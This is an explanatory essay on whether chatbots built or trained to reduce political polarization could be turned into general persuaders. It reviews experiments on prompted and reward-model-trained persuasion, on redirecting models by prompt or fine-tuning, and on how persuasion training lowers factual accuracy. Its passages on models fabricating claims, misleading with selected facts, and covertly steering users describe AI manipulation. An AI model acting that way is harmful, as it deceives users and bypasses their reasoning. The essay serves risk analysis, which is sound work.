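# The dual-use risk of training chatbots to reduce political polarization

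## Why a chatbot that reduces polarization might also be a general persuader

A depolarizing chatbot is meant to make people's political positions less extreme or to make them dislike their political opponents less. Researchers have tested such chatbots on several thousand people, mostly in the United States, and conversations of five or ten minutes often shift attitudes measurably. Training a model to do this well may also make it good at changing minds in general. The developer, a government or anyone else with access could then use that ability for another purpose. How serious this risk is depends on what the training teaches the model and on how much someone who wanted to mislead the public could already do without such training.

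### Polarization, persuasion and manipulation

Issue polarization is the distance between people's positions on a policy question, as when one neighbour wants to ban private handguns and another wants no restrictions. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side, as when those neighbours stop greeting each other during an election. Researchers usually measure issue polarization with scales of agreement and affective polarization with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, also measure perceived issue polarization, which is how far apart people believe the two sides are.

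Ideological and affective polarization can change separately. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that AI help with writing political comments may reinforce people's views while making the comments less hostile, because the AI tends to affirm what a user already thinks. Less polarization is also not always better. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) points out that meeting in the middle is not a reasonable goal when one side holds racist or otherwise anti-democratic positions. The people in charge of a chatbot therefore have to decide which changes of attitude it should aim for, and those changes are "approved" only in the sense that these people chose them.

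Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by how each works. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and reasons and leaves the listener free to weigh them, as when a doctor shows a patient the trial results for a drug. Manipulation bypasses the listener's reasoning, as when a salesman plays on a customer's fear of missing out. Deception is a special case of manipulation in which the speaker deliberately causes a false belief, for instance by inventing a rival buyer. A chatbot that used only rational persuasion could still raise concern about dual use, because an honest, well-informed advocate is useful to whoever chooses the cause.

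### How a chatbot gets its behaviour

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters so that new letters follow the house style. Persuasion post-training is post-training meant to make the model change more minds. It can use a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies by predicting how far each one will change the listener's mind.

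A system prompt is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that an operator writes before the conversation begins. It doesn't change the model itself. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers that training sets) anyone can download. Anyone with the necessary computing resources can then modify the model, whereas users of a closed model receive only its outputs.

The difference between prompting and training matters because the best-known work in this area involved no persuasion training. Interest in using AI persuasion for good ends largely goes back to *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked each to describe it and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo received this description and an instruction to "very effectively persuade"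 the person against the theory. After three rounds of conversation, lasting about eight minutes on average, belief on a 0–100 scale had fallen by 16.8 points more than in a control group in one study, and by 12.3 points more in another. Two months later the belief had not recovered. The result was a surprise because many psychologists had thought that conspiracy theories satisfy needs that facts don't address, and researchers soon tried similar conversations on political polarization.

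Most of the depolarizing chatbots tested so far were prompted rather than trained. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, gave GPT-4o a system prompt to move people toward the midpoint of an opinion scale. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, prompted the same model to answer as a typical member of the other party. Kim and colleagues also used prompted OpenAI models, as did Hruschka and Appel.

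The exceptions had other training goals. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes DepolarizingGPT, a model fine-tuned on a think tank's writings and similar material. The training shaped what the model said and did not measure whether readers changed position. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, which drafts joint statements for groups that disagree. Its reward model predicts how much each member will agree with a draft, so the system looks for wording that suits the members' existing views, although the groups did end up less divided. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) rewards a model for politically balanced wording in its own answers. None of these projects rewarded a model for how much a user's attitude changed. The risk therefore arises if a developer wants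 a larger effect than prompting gives and starts to train a model for it.

### The argument in four links

An item or skill is dual use when it can serve both an approved purpose and a harmful one. A locksmith's training, for example, can be used to let a family back into its own house or to break into a stranger's. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, write that "persuasive capacity is fundamentally dual-use", and Walter warns of the same potential in depolarizing chatbots. Lira Luttges and colleagues also write that "persuasive power cuts both ways", but they are referring to accidental harm, in which a chatbot that caricatures the other party could entrench the stereotypes it should correct.

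For the deliberate version, the argument needs all four of the following links.

1. Optimizing for an approved attitude change is optimizing for attitude change. Training needs a number to push up. Suppose a developer wants users to end nearer to the midpoint *m* of a scale, and writes *a* for a user's position before the conversation and *b* for the position after it. A natural reward is |*a* − *m*| − |*b* − *m*|, the distance by which the user has come closer. For a user who starts above *m* and does not overshoot it, this reduces to *a* − *b*, which is plain movement. The developer's reasons for choosing *m* appear nowhere in the formula, and neither does the way in which the model got the user to move. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, have built something close to this with simulated listeners. Part of their reward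 rises when the listener, itself a language model, becomes likelier to report being "more open to what is being proposed". Each training scenario fills in what the proposal is, in fields from healthcare to financial advice. A developer can of course add other terms to a reward, such as a penalty for false claims, and the link then holds only for the part that measures movement.

2. Much of what the model learns does not depend on the direction. Some of it surely does: arguments for keeping aid to Ukraine at its present level are no help in selling a tax cut. Other lessons travel better, such as answering the objection a person actually raised. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom and estimated that the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation explained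 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across their conditions. They also trained one reward model on 56,283 conversations covering 707 issues, with liberal and conservative stances alike. It made open-weight models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive, meaning that average agreement moved that much further on a 0–100 scale. But the training data covered both directions from the start. The result leaves open whether a model trained only toward moderation would push equally well toward an extreme.

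3. Someone can change the direction cheaply. The cheapest way is to rewrite the system prompt: Walter's control group talked to the same GPT-4o, under instructions to leave people more confident in the view they already had. Fine-tuning takes more work, though not a great deal. The project behind DepolarizingGPT used the same OpenAI service to make a LeftWingGPT and a RightWingGPT, each from a little over 30,000 snippets of text. With open weights, no company stands between the model and the person retraining it. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 to about 9 percentage points, which put it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The reward model that did this was itself a fine-tuned GPT-4o, however, so anyone repeating the exercise would need a good reward model as well as the small one. Redirection for this reason covers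 the parts used in training too, and a reward model may be the more valuable thing to take.

4. Existing safeguards and tests would not stop the redirection or notice it. A chatbot that coaxes people toward a compromise and one that coaxes them toward a party line both hold civil, fact-filled conversations about politics, and a filter for abuse would pass both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulative outputs as hard to identify, and expects that measures against manipulation will probably curtail useful applications in education and commerce as well. Company testing is uneven, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories of its safety framework in 2025. Still, this link does not hold for every model. When Costello and colleagues instructed models to argue for conspiracy theories in their 2026 experiments, ordinary GPT-4o did so in 97% of conversations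 and the later GPT-5.2 in only 21%. Conspiracy theories are arguably an easy case for a safeguard, since most of them are false. Ordinary partisan advocacy is harder to refuse on principle.

### Three replies

One reply is that ordinary models are already persuasive, so a depolarizing chatbot would add little for someone who wants to mislead voters. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, standard GPT-4o without persuasion training raised belief by 11.9 points when told to promote a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when told to argue against one. The reward model of Hackenburg and colleagues increased the persuasive effect of the strongest commercial models of the time by only about 0.6 percentage points on average. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made small models considerably more persuasive, but still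 less persuasive than frontier models without that training.

Hackenburg and colleagues reach a more worrying conclusion. They think their reward-model gains are probably a lower bound, and they found a gap of 3.5 percentage points between two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's post-training. Liu and colleagues report a larger gain. Their trained model, with 4 billion parameters, won full acceptance in 52.5% of simulated conversations, compared with 25.8% for the best of five untrained models, some much larger. But the test used the same simulated listener as the training, which favours the trained model, and it involved no humans. The reply looks strong for models already near the frontier and weaker for small open-weight ones.

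Another reply accepts that models persuade but holds that developers can tie the persuasion to truth. Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against them stayed at about 11. They conclude that it is "possible for the right guardrails to favor accurate beliefs". Such an instruction would make a depolarizing chatbot harder to redirect toward falsehoods, although some of the effect survived because the model arranged true statements misleadingly. It offers less protection against redirection toward another contested policy, because fact-checking cannot settle how many immigrants a country should admit, or whether the midpoint that a depolarizing chatbot argues for is right.

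The remaining reply is that a chatbot can reduce hostility without pushing any position. In an early experiment reported by The Decoder, a language model suggested more considerate wording to people in online political arguments. Divisiveness fell, but policy views did not change. Kim and colleagues write that "reducing polarization need not require persuasion". In their experiment with 1,983 American adults, some participants talked to a chatbot that presented itself as a member of the opposing party who agreed with them on an issue. Their affective polarization was 5.3 points lower afterward than that of participants whose chatbot presented itself as an agreeing member of their own party, from a starting average of 47.5, with no corresponding change in their own positions. Lira Luttges and colleagues found that ten minutes with a chatbot speaking for the other side raised warmth toward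 that side by 4.3 points. Most of this gain faded within a week in their follow-up study, and most of the effects that Kim and colleagues found were gone after a month.

Whether this counts as avoiding persuasion depends partly on the definition. Kim and colleagues mean that nobody's policy position moved, whereas Akbulut and colleagues count any influence directed at changing beliefs or behaviour as persuasion, which would include making people warmer toward their opponents. Chatbots can also make people feel colder toward a group. One that posed as a fellow party member who disagreed made participants about 2 points colder toward their own party. A model trained to raise thermometer readings might therefore learn something a propagandist could use, but it would not be trained to argue people into supporting a policy.

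## How depolarizing chatbots are built and what they achieve

Researchers have built three main kinds of depolarizing chatbot. Some try to persuade people to take a moderate position, some argue against whatever the person believes, and the rest ask questions or play a role and leave the conclusion to the person. The designs differ in the developer's aim and in where that aim is written down, usually the system prompt. Both differences matter for dual use, because a would-be manipulator has less to redirect in a chatbot that doesn't argue for a position.

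### Persuading people toward a midpoint

Walter's chatbot had the most explicit target. The system prompt described GPT-4o as a "skilled, neutral persuader" and gave it the goal of bringing everyone to point 4 on a seven-point scale about American support for Ukraine. Point 1 meant stopping all support, point 4 keeping it at its current level, and point 7 doing whatever it takes for Ukraine to win. If people at either end refused to move to 4, the chatbot was to move them at least one step, to 2 or 6. An extra system message gave the model the participant's starting opinion and no other personal information.

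The prompt also contained fact-checked arguments for each side. For people who wanted less aid, Walter supplied the argument that aid to Ukraine came to only about 0.35% of American GDP, under the heading "We don't pay all that much". For people who wanted more, he supplied the argument that the United States had already spent about $175 billion, under the heading "We pay a lot". The first list also appeals to the moral duty to help Ukrainians who have fled or been injured, and the second to the moral duty to end the dying. All of this can be accurate, but which facts people heard depended on their starting opinion, and the prompt already contained material for pushing them in either direction.

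The chatbot was also instructed to use colloquial language, make participants like it, and say openly that it thought the moderate position was best. It was to end the conversation only once it knew that the participant was convinced.

The first experiment, in December 2024, involved 811 Americans, none of whom had chosen the midpoint (point 4) at the start. They could talk to a chatbot for up to six minutes. Afterwards, 32.8% of those given the depolarizing chatbot were closer to the midpoint and 62% had not moved. In the control group, 9.1% were closer. The average distance from the midpoint fell by 0.39 of a step more with the depolarizing chatbot than in the control group. Walter describes this as a reduction of about 20 percentage points, probably by expressing the fall as a share of people's starting distance from the midpoint. That figure is not comparable with the percentage points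 in most persuasion studies. On a 0–100 scale, 0.39 of a step would be about 6.5 points.

The effect lasted fairly well. About a month later, 70% of the participants answered the Ukraine question again in a survey that Walter had disguised as another researcher's by changing the name and layout. The difference between the groups was still statistically significant.

Walter calls its control chatbot neutral, although it had instructions to strengthen people's existing views. If this had made people more extreme, it would have inflated the apparent effect of the depolarizing chatbot. But only 6.7% of the control group moved away from the midpoint, and the gap between the average liberal and the average conservative barely changed, from 1.80 steps to 1.84. In the treated group, the same gap shrank from 1.86 to 1.58. These results are weak evidence about how well GPT-4o could be misused to make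 people more extreme, because the control chatbot was supposed to prevent changes of opinion.

Feelings toward opponents changed much less than opinions. Walter found no difference between the groups in warmth toward people with a very different view, or in the belief that such people share one's moral values. After the conversation, the treated group reported understanding opponents better than the other group did, but it had scored about 2.5 points higher on that question before the conversation, so some of the difference may have been there from the start. Participants could also copy a ready-made message to their representative in Congress, but too few did so to show any effect on behaviour.

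Walter's second experiment, in August 2025, compared the AI with human persuaders and with a written list of arguments. The topic was whether the United States should reduce the number of immigrants it admits each year. Some participants talked to GPT-4o. Others talked to a participant from the opposite side, who was told to move them toward the midpoint without lying and would earn a $1 bonus for changing their mind. The rest read the list of arguments that the chatbot and the human persuaders had received. Walter gives the sample as 838 in the abstract, but 1,122 people completed the experiment, or 847 without the 275 who did the persuading.

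The average distance from the midpoint fell by 0.14 of a step after participants talked to the AI, by 0.10 after they talked to a human and by 0.24 after they read the text. The three treatments did not differ significantly, and the change after talking to a human was not significant by itself. Walter finds it striking that a general-purpose model with no special training can match motivated people on a contentious topic, but also notes that a page of text did at least as well as the model.

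The chatbot's contribution may have been even smaller than 0.14 of a step, because this experiment had no untreated group and the figures are only before-and-after changes. The human persuaders' own opinions moved 0.12 of a step toward the midpoint, almost as far as those of the people the AI was trying to persuade. Nobody had been assigned to persuade the persuaders, though their shift wasn't pure drift, since they had seen the arguments and spoken to an opponent.

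Walter also looked at why the conversations had no advantage. The AI used more arguments than the humans, a median of five per conversation compared with three. Within the AI conversations, each additional argument was associated with about 0.1 of a step less movement toward the midpoint. Walter takes this to mean that the extra arguments added little new information, and calls some of them "AI slop". But the chatbot may also have given stubborn participants more arguments because it kept trying until they agreed. People moved further when they reported learning something new and trusting the source, while enjoying the conversation made no separate difference.

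The effects on feelings were again modest. After talking to the AI, people's agreement that their opponents shared their moral values rose by 2.9 points out of 100. Warmth toward opponents rose by 2.5 points, which was not significant at the 5% level. When participants could give part of a dollar to someone with the opposing view, they gave about the same amount in all three conditions.

In the dual-use warning, Walter names public institutions such as Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education as possible users, alongside partisan groups and foreign adversaries. Ukraine was chosen as a topic partly because foreign adversaries might try to influence Western opinion on it. The warning is reasonable, but it applies to ordinary GPT-4o with a page or two of instructions.

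### Arguing against the user

Hruschka and Appel used a system prompt that instructed their chatbot, GPT-4o-mini, to disagree with each participant rather than argue for a fixed position. They asked participants about Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy, and picked the issue on which each person was most extreme. The participant wrote a few sentences defending that opinion, and the chatbot argued against what they had written.

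This kind of chatbot moderates people only because they start far from the middle. Participants began an average of about 4.1 points from the midpoint, out of a possible 5, so nearly any movement toward the other side counted as moderation. The same instruction could easily push someone slightly left of centre past the midpoint.

The 1,035 participants came from two experiments, one with 508 Democrats and Republicans and the other with 527 people chosen to resemble the American population. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. One version of the chatbot was blunt. Another was "receptive", meaning it hedged its claims and acknowledged the other person's view. A third was also receptive but added active listening, such as asking questions. A control group chatted about firefighters.

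The blunt chatbot and the listening chatbot moderated people's positions about equally, by 0.28 and 0.27 standard deviations compared with the control group. A standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary, and effects of 0.2 to 0.3 are usually considered small. These figures combine both experiments. In the first experiment alone, positions did not differ significantly between the groups.

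Style affected feelings much more than opinions. Users of the listening chatbot felt 0.23 standard deviations warmer toward opponents than the control group did, and 0.55 standard deviations warmer than users of the blunt one. The blunt chatbot thus seems to have made people colder toward their opponents while moderating their opinions, and a developer who measured only opinions would have judged the two versions equally good.

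Participants were also far more willing to talk again to the listening chatbot than to the blunt one, by 1.35 standard deviations. This would help anyone who wants repeated access to the same people, whatever cause they promote. Hruschka and Appel warn that political actors could use such conversations to spread views that are unacceptable in a democracy. But they measured the effects only immediately after the conversation, so it isn't clear how much of the change lasted.

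*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful test of whether the chatbot's arguments were what mattered. Of the 527 Americans in the study, 469 talked to GPT-5.1 and 58 wrote an essay without AI. In each group, some people had to defend their own opinion and the rest had to play devil's advocate by defending the opposite one. The chatbot always took the other side from the participant, so devil's advocates argued against a chatbot that defended what they really believed.

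Participants who defended their own view against the chatbot showed larger immediate falls in both issue and affective polarization than those who played devil's advocate, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Research on classroom debates had suggested the opposite, since people who have to come up with arguments for the other side may persuade themselves. Facing an opposing chatbot moved people's positions 0.43 standard deviations further than writing an essay did. A chatbot that argued for the participant's real opinion produced no such gain, and devil's advocates who faced it reported less empathy with the other side's perspective than those who wrote alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing an eloquent defence of their own beliefs discouraged people from reconsidering them.

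The essay group was small, so the comparisons with it are imprecise. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the chatbot's arguments caused much of the effect, moving people toward whichever side they supported. Zhu and colleagues estimate that changes of position could account for only 15% of the advantage in affective polarization. Whether the chatbot acted as a debating opponent or a collaborator made no significant difference to people defending their own view. This agrees with Hruschka and Appel's result for positions but not with their result for feelings.

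Participants also did not change their minds on three other issues that the conversation hadn't touched. Two weeks later, the improvement in their feelings toward opponents was gone, although the questions were then about opponents on a new topic. Devil's advocates became slightly better at taking other people's perspectives between the two sessions, but Zhu and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory.

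### Dialogue without a target position

A Socratic chatbot asks people to explain their thinking. The Stanford working paper *Beyond argumentation* describes two experiments with 5,000 participants on deliberation.io, a platform for research on public deliberation. The chatbot prompted users to give supporting arguments and was meant to improve their reasoning rather than win agreement with a particular policy.

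In one experiment, this reduced extreme positions on gun regulation related to mental health more than reflective writing or AI help with either emotions or grammar did. The other experiment covered abortion, handguns and voter ID, and used grammar correction as the comparison. People with extreme positions again became more moderate, donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effects were largest for abortion, the issue on which the parties initially agreed most. After a month the results were mixed, and there was little spillover to other issues.

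The conversations seem to have worked by getting participants to consider other perspectives, since their arguments did not improve. Participants felt as much in control as those in the comparison groups, which is encouraging, but people can feel in control while someone's questions are steering them. The effects were concentrated among people who had little confidence in their opinions, took cues from political elites and rarely talked to members of the other party. Such people may well be easy to influence by other means too.

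This approach is already used outside research. According to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025), the Stanford lab and its partners at MIT deployed the platform in Washington, D.C., city proceedings in July 2025.

Kim and colleagues also did not specify what the user should come to think. Their prompt gave GPT-4.1 a character to play, with a party and an opinion that each either matched the participant's or did not, making four combinations. When the chatbot played a member of the other party who agreed with them, people became warmer toward that party. They also saw the two parties as 9.6 points closer together on the issue than did people who had met an agreeing member of their own party, from a starting gap of 49.5. A fellow partisan who disagreed reduced the perceived gap by 4.6 points, mainly by making people feel further from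 their own side.

People's own positions did not change even though the chatbot disagreed with them in two of the four combinations, which may seem to conflict with Hruschka and Appel's results. One possible explanation is that Kim and colleagues asked for a civil conversation of at most four exchanges with someone who held a view, whereas Hruschka and Appel asked for counterarguments. The chatbot in the study by Kim and colleagues may therefore have expressed disagreement without trying to win the argument.

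A chatbot in this role can still mislead. Participants thought the chatbots that broke party expectations were less representative of real partisans, and if they were right, some of the new warmth rested on a false impression. Participants were also more satisfied with the fellow partisan who agreed with them than with any other version, so a company that wanted to please its users would have a reason to offer that version, even though it did the least to reduce polarization.

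All of these systems except LlamaLo get their aims from a prompt. In *Talk to the machine*, Ben-David Kolikant, Hadar and Salman (2026) fine-tuned this educational chatbot on a collection of productive discussions. It is meant to expose students to conflicting viewpoints and make them examine their own. An early version started from Llama 2, a small open-weight model from Meta, and used 1,000 discussions from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. They can award a "delta" to anyone who changes or broadens their view. The developers hoped that the model would learn the ground rules of discussions that change or broaden people's views.

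LlamaLo's developers therefore built its aim into their choice of training examples. Those examples favour no political position, but they come from a forum that honours people for changing others' minds. A model that imitates them could learn something about persuasion as well as good manners, though it's hard to say whether LlamaLo did. Ben-David Kolikant and colleagues analysed ten discussions and found that it questioned assumptions and offered relevant knowledge but sometimes had a negative tone or showed bias. That sample is large enough to describe LlamaLo's style, but too small to estimate its effect on polarization.

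### Whether moderation is a neutral goal

Walter's view of the midpoint seems to have shifted. In the September 2025 version of the paper, Walter called it a "debatable design choice" and contrasted political opinions with conspiracy theories, where scientific evidence can show which belief is correct. Walter justified the choice by saying that people tend to prefer the status quo and that the midpoint, point 4, would have been the most common answer if the experiment had not excluded those who chose it. By December, the paper described the midpoint as a natural and neutral reference point.

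Neither popularity nor a preference for the status quo makes the midpoint neutral. If popularity were enough, a developer could justify moving everyone toward whichever opinion was currently most popular. The preference for the status quo is a fact about psychology, and it doesn't show that the status quo deserves support.

The midpoint also depends on how the researcher words the question. On Ukraine it meant keeping the existing policy, while on immigration it meant being "in between" on the statement that the United States should admit fewer people. Someone happy with current immigration levels has good reason to disagree with that statement, and several of the arguments Walter supplied for disagreeing defend those levels. Moving this person to the midpoint therefore means making them more sympathetic to a cut. If the statement had been that the country should admit more people, moving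 them to the midpoint would have meant making them more sympathetic to an increase.

When opinion leans to one side, a depolarizing chatbot can also change what the electorate wants, even if it treats every voter by the same rule. In the Ukraine experiment the average starting position was about 3.9, so drawing both sides inward hardly changed the average. But suppose that 70 of 100 voters are at point 6 and 30 are at point 2. The average is 4.8, and a clear majority wants more aid. A perfectly successful depolarizing chatbot would bring everyone to 4, and that majority would be gone.

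A critique in Communications of the ACM raises a related objection to the Habermas Machine, the system that drafts joint statements for groups. It argues that maximizing agreement neglects the place of pluralism and conflict in democracy, and that finding consensus without human interaction is not really deliberation. The objection is stronger against a chatbot whose developer has chosen the position before anyone speaks, because the Habermas Machine at least starts with the group members' own opinions.

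There is still a reasonable case for moderation. Very polarized voters make compromise difficult, and Hruschka and Appel argue that cooperation on something like the federal budget becomes easier once people stop seeing the issue as black and white. They also limited their experiments to issues on which they considered both sides democratically legitimate. This is a good argument for wanting people to be less rigid, but a weaker one for wanting them to choose a particular answer.

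Other projects try to move people in a particular direction rather than toward the middle. In *Can AI help reduce prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to hold individual conversations with Americans about transgender rights, matching the arguments to each person's moral values. Support for transgender rights rose on several measures, though the gains had shrunk a week later. Crabtree and colleagues present this as a way to reduce prejudice, and many people would agree that reducing hostility toward a minority is good. But the result they report is greater support for one side of a dispute that divides American voters, and someone on the other side could fairly describe the same conversations as political advocacy.

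Their analysis suggests moral matching played a key role in the effect. Finding out what a person values and arguing from there could serve many causes, including opposition to the same rights.

### Which designs contain a persuader

Walter's chatbot and the one used by Crabtree and colleagues are clearly meant to persuade people of a particular view. Hruschka and Appel's chatbot is also meant to persuade, but the direction in which it tries to move people depends on the user. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot argued in every conversation, but only some participants heard arguments against their beliefs. In all these cases, the model could already argue before the researchers wrote a prompt. The researchers added a direction for the arguments and some rules of conduct, and in Walter's case a set of facts.

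The Socratic chatbot and the role-playing chatbot of Kim and colleagues do not need to argue for a policy. Their instructions don't name a desired position, so a dishonest developer couldn't misuse them just by replacing one position with another. But the chatbots still influence people, and such a developer could write leading questions or invent an unrepresentative opponent.

LlamaLo is harder to classify because it has no position to defend, but its early training material came from people trying to change one another's minds.

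A chatbot whose prompt sets no target could also be given one later through training. In the Stanford experiments, researchers judged the Socratic chatbot partly by whether people with extreme positions became more moderate. As long as researchers write the instructions and use that measure only for evaluation, the chatbot isn't trained to make people more moderate. If they rewarded a model for improving the measure, it could learn which questions lead people to the desired answer and might start to persuade them.

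## Training a model to change minds

The best evidence on training a model based on how much it changes people's views comes from experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in Science in December 2025. They trained models to argue for any political position the researchers assigned, and measured the effect on people.

### Imitating success and predicting it

The training material came from conversations with British adults. Participants rated a policy on three 0–100 questions, talked to a model for about nine minutes, and answered the same questions again. Researchers instructed the model to persuade them of a stated position without revealing this goal. A control group chatted about something harmless, such as cats or office work. The first of the three studies had 29,560 participants and produced tens of thousands of transcripts, each with a measured change in attitude.

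The simpler way to use these transcripts was to train models to imitate the most persuasive ones. Hackenburg and colleagues discarded the conversations held by the weakest models. For the rest, they predicted each participant's final attitude from the person's starting attitude, background and assigned issue. They kept the quarter of conversations in which participants' final attitudes most exceeded the prediction, and used about 9,300 of them to fine-tune two open-weight models from Meta, the small Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B.

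The alternative was to train a reward model to predict success. The researchers cut 56,283 conversations into partial transcripts (the first turn, the first two turns and so on) and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o to predict from each one how far the person's views would have moved by the end. It also learned to predict the person's next message and their ratings of the conversation, which helped prevent overfitting. At every turn of a new conversation, the talking model wrote 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the third study, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. The reward model chose among replies the talking model could already write and did not change the talking model's parameters.

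Imitation added 0.26 percentage points to the persuasive effect of the two Llama models, which was not statistically significant. The reward model added 2.32 points, about a third of the 7.3-point baseline, which brought the small Llama model level with the August 2024 GPT-4o.

Noise may explain why imitation had so little effect. A participant can finish 15 points higher than expected because the chatbot made a good argument, or because they were careless with the slider. The top quarter of conversations includes both kinds, so the model learns to copy some transcripts that scored well by chance. The reward model was trained on the failures as well as the successes, so it had a better chance of learning what separated them.

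A smaller experiment found the opposite pattern. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Successive versions of Llama-3.1-8B wrote most of the texts. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on persuasive arguments, its texts moved readers 0.30 standard deviations further than the previous version's. Training it next to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim made almost no further difference (0.03).

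This result calls for caution. Both stages drew on the same collection of arguments, so the later one added little new material. Texts by GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, which is odd because a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points in the British experiments. Dalmiere and colleagues also did not preregister their study. The larger experiment deserves more weight, but it doesn't show that imitation never works. Imitation is also the cheapest method for someone without a large supply of measured conversations.

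The much smaller gain on commercial models, about 0.6 points on average, came from the third study alone. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose between. They regard their gains as a lower bound because each conversation had a fixed persuasion strategy. The reward model could pick the best of 12 stories, for example, but could not replace a story with a statistic.

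The most persuasive combination of model, instructions, personal information and training had an estimated average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for a typical condition. Among people who disagreed at the start, the estimated effect was 26.1 points.

All these figures come from people whom researchers paid to discuss politics with a chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment on universal basic income in which hidden persuasion over eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use had little effect, although a single open conversation in a survey moved people 0.36 standard deviations against their initial view. A reward model trained on survey conversations learns what works on people who have agreed to have one. Most depolarizing chatbots have had this kind of audience, so the training would probably suit them well,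 whereas a propagandist would first have to get people to agree to the conversation.

### Facts as the main tool

To find out what made the models persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave them one of eight sets of instructions. The most effective set told the model to lead with facts and evidence, especially ones the person was unlikely to know. Its effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views at length, did worse than the bare instruction. So did moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, although matching arguments to moral values seemed to help in Crabtree and colleagues' work on transgender rights. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

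The researchers call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation was strong (0.77) but very uncertain (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99), because there were only eight sets to compare. The pattern held when they used participants' own reports of how much they had learned instead of the number of claims.

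Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive model, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, made more than 25 claims per conversation under the fact-based instructions and fewer than 10 under the others. Few people can type that many relevant facts in nine minutes, so the researchers predicted that AI might outdo even elite human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested this prediction with the same fact-based strategy. Ordinary people moved their conversation partners by 4.7 points, and the AI moved its partners by 8.2 points more. It beat the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, and it also beat expert persuaders.

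Information density appears to explain only a small part of the reward model's effect. The reward model led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. This estimate is rough because the 0.30 figure comes from comparing instructions, not training methods. Still, it suggests that most of the gain came from something other than the number of claims, perhaps better-chosen facts or better responses to what the person had just written. Either skill would be more worrying for dual use than listing statistics, which anyone can already ask a model to do.

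### The cost in accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the fact-based instructions, versus 78% under the other instructions. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims in the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points. In the most persuasive combination, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

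Imitation, by contrast, raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and barely changed persuasion. The training set excluded conversations by the weakest models, so the Llama models may have learned to be more careful by imitating better-informed ones.

The link between persuasion and inaccuracy has two possible explanations. False claims may persuade better than true ones, in which case training for persuasion rewards lying. Alternatively, models may make more mistakes simply because they say more. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation and offer two pieces of evidence for it.

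Researchers explicitly told Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model under the ordinary fact-based instructions. The model told to fabricate made more inaccurate claims but was not more persuasive. Its measured effect was 0.73 points smaller, though this difference was not significant. When the researchers compared conditions with the same total number of claims, more inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion in any of their studies.

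*How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests as an explanation that a model making more and more claims eventually runs out of reliable facts and turns to weaker material.

The evidence that the inaccuracy is a by-product is reasonable but not strong. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment hardly tested how persuasive a model could be if it lied much more. In part of the first study, each additional inaccurate claim was associated with 3.45 points less persuasion, but that study included some very small models that were bad at both facts and arguments. In the second and third studies, the figure was only about 0.3 points.

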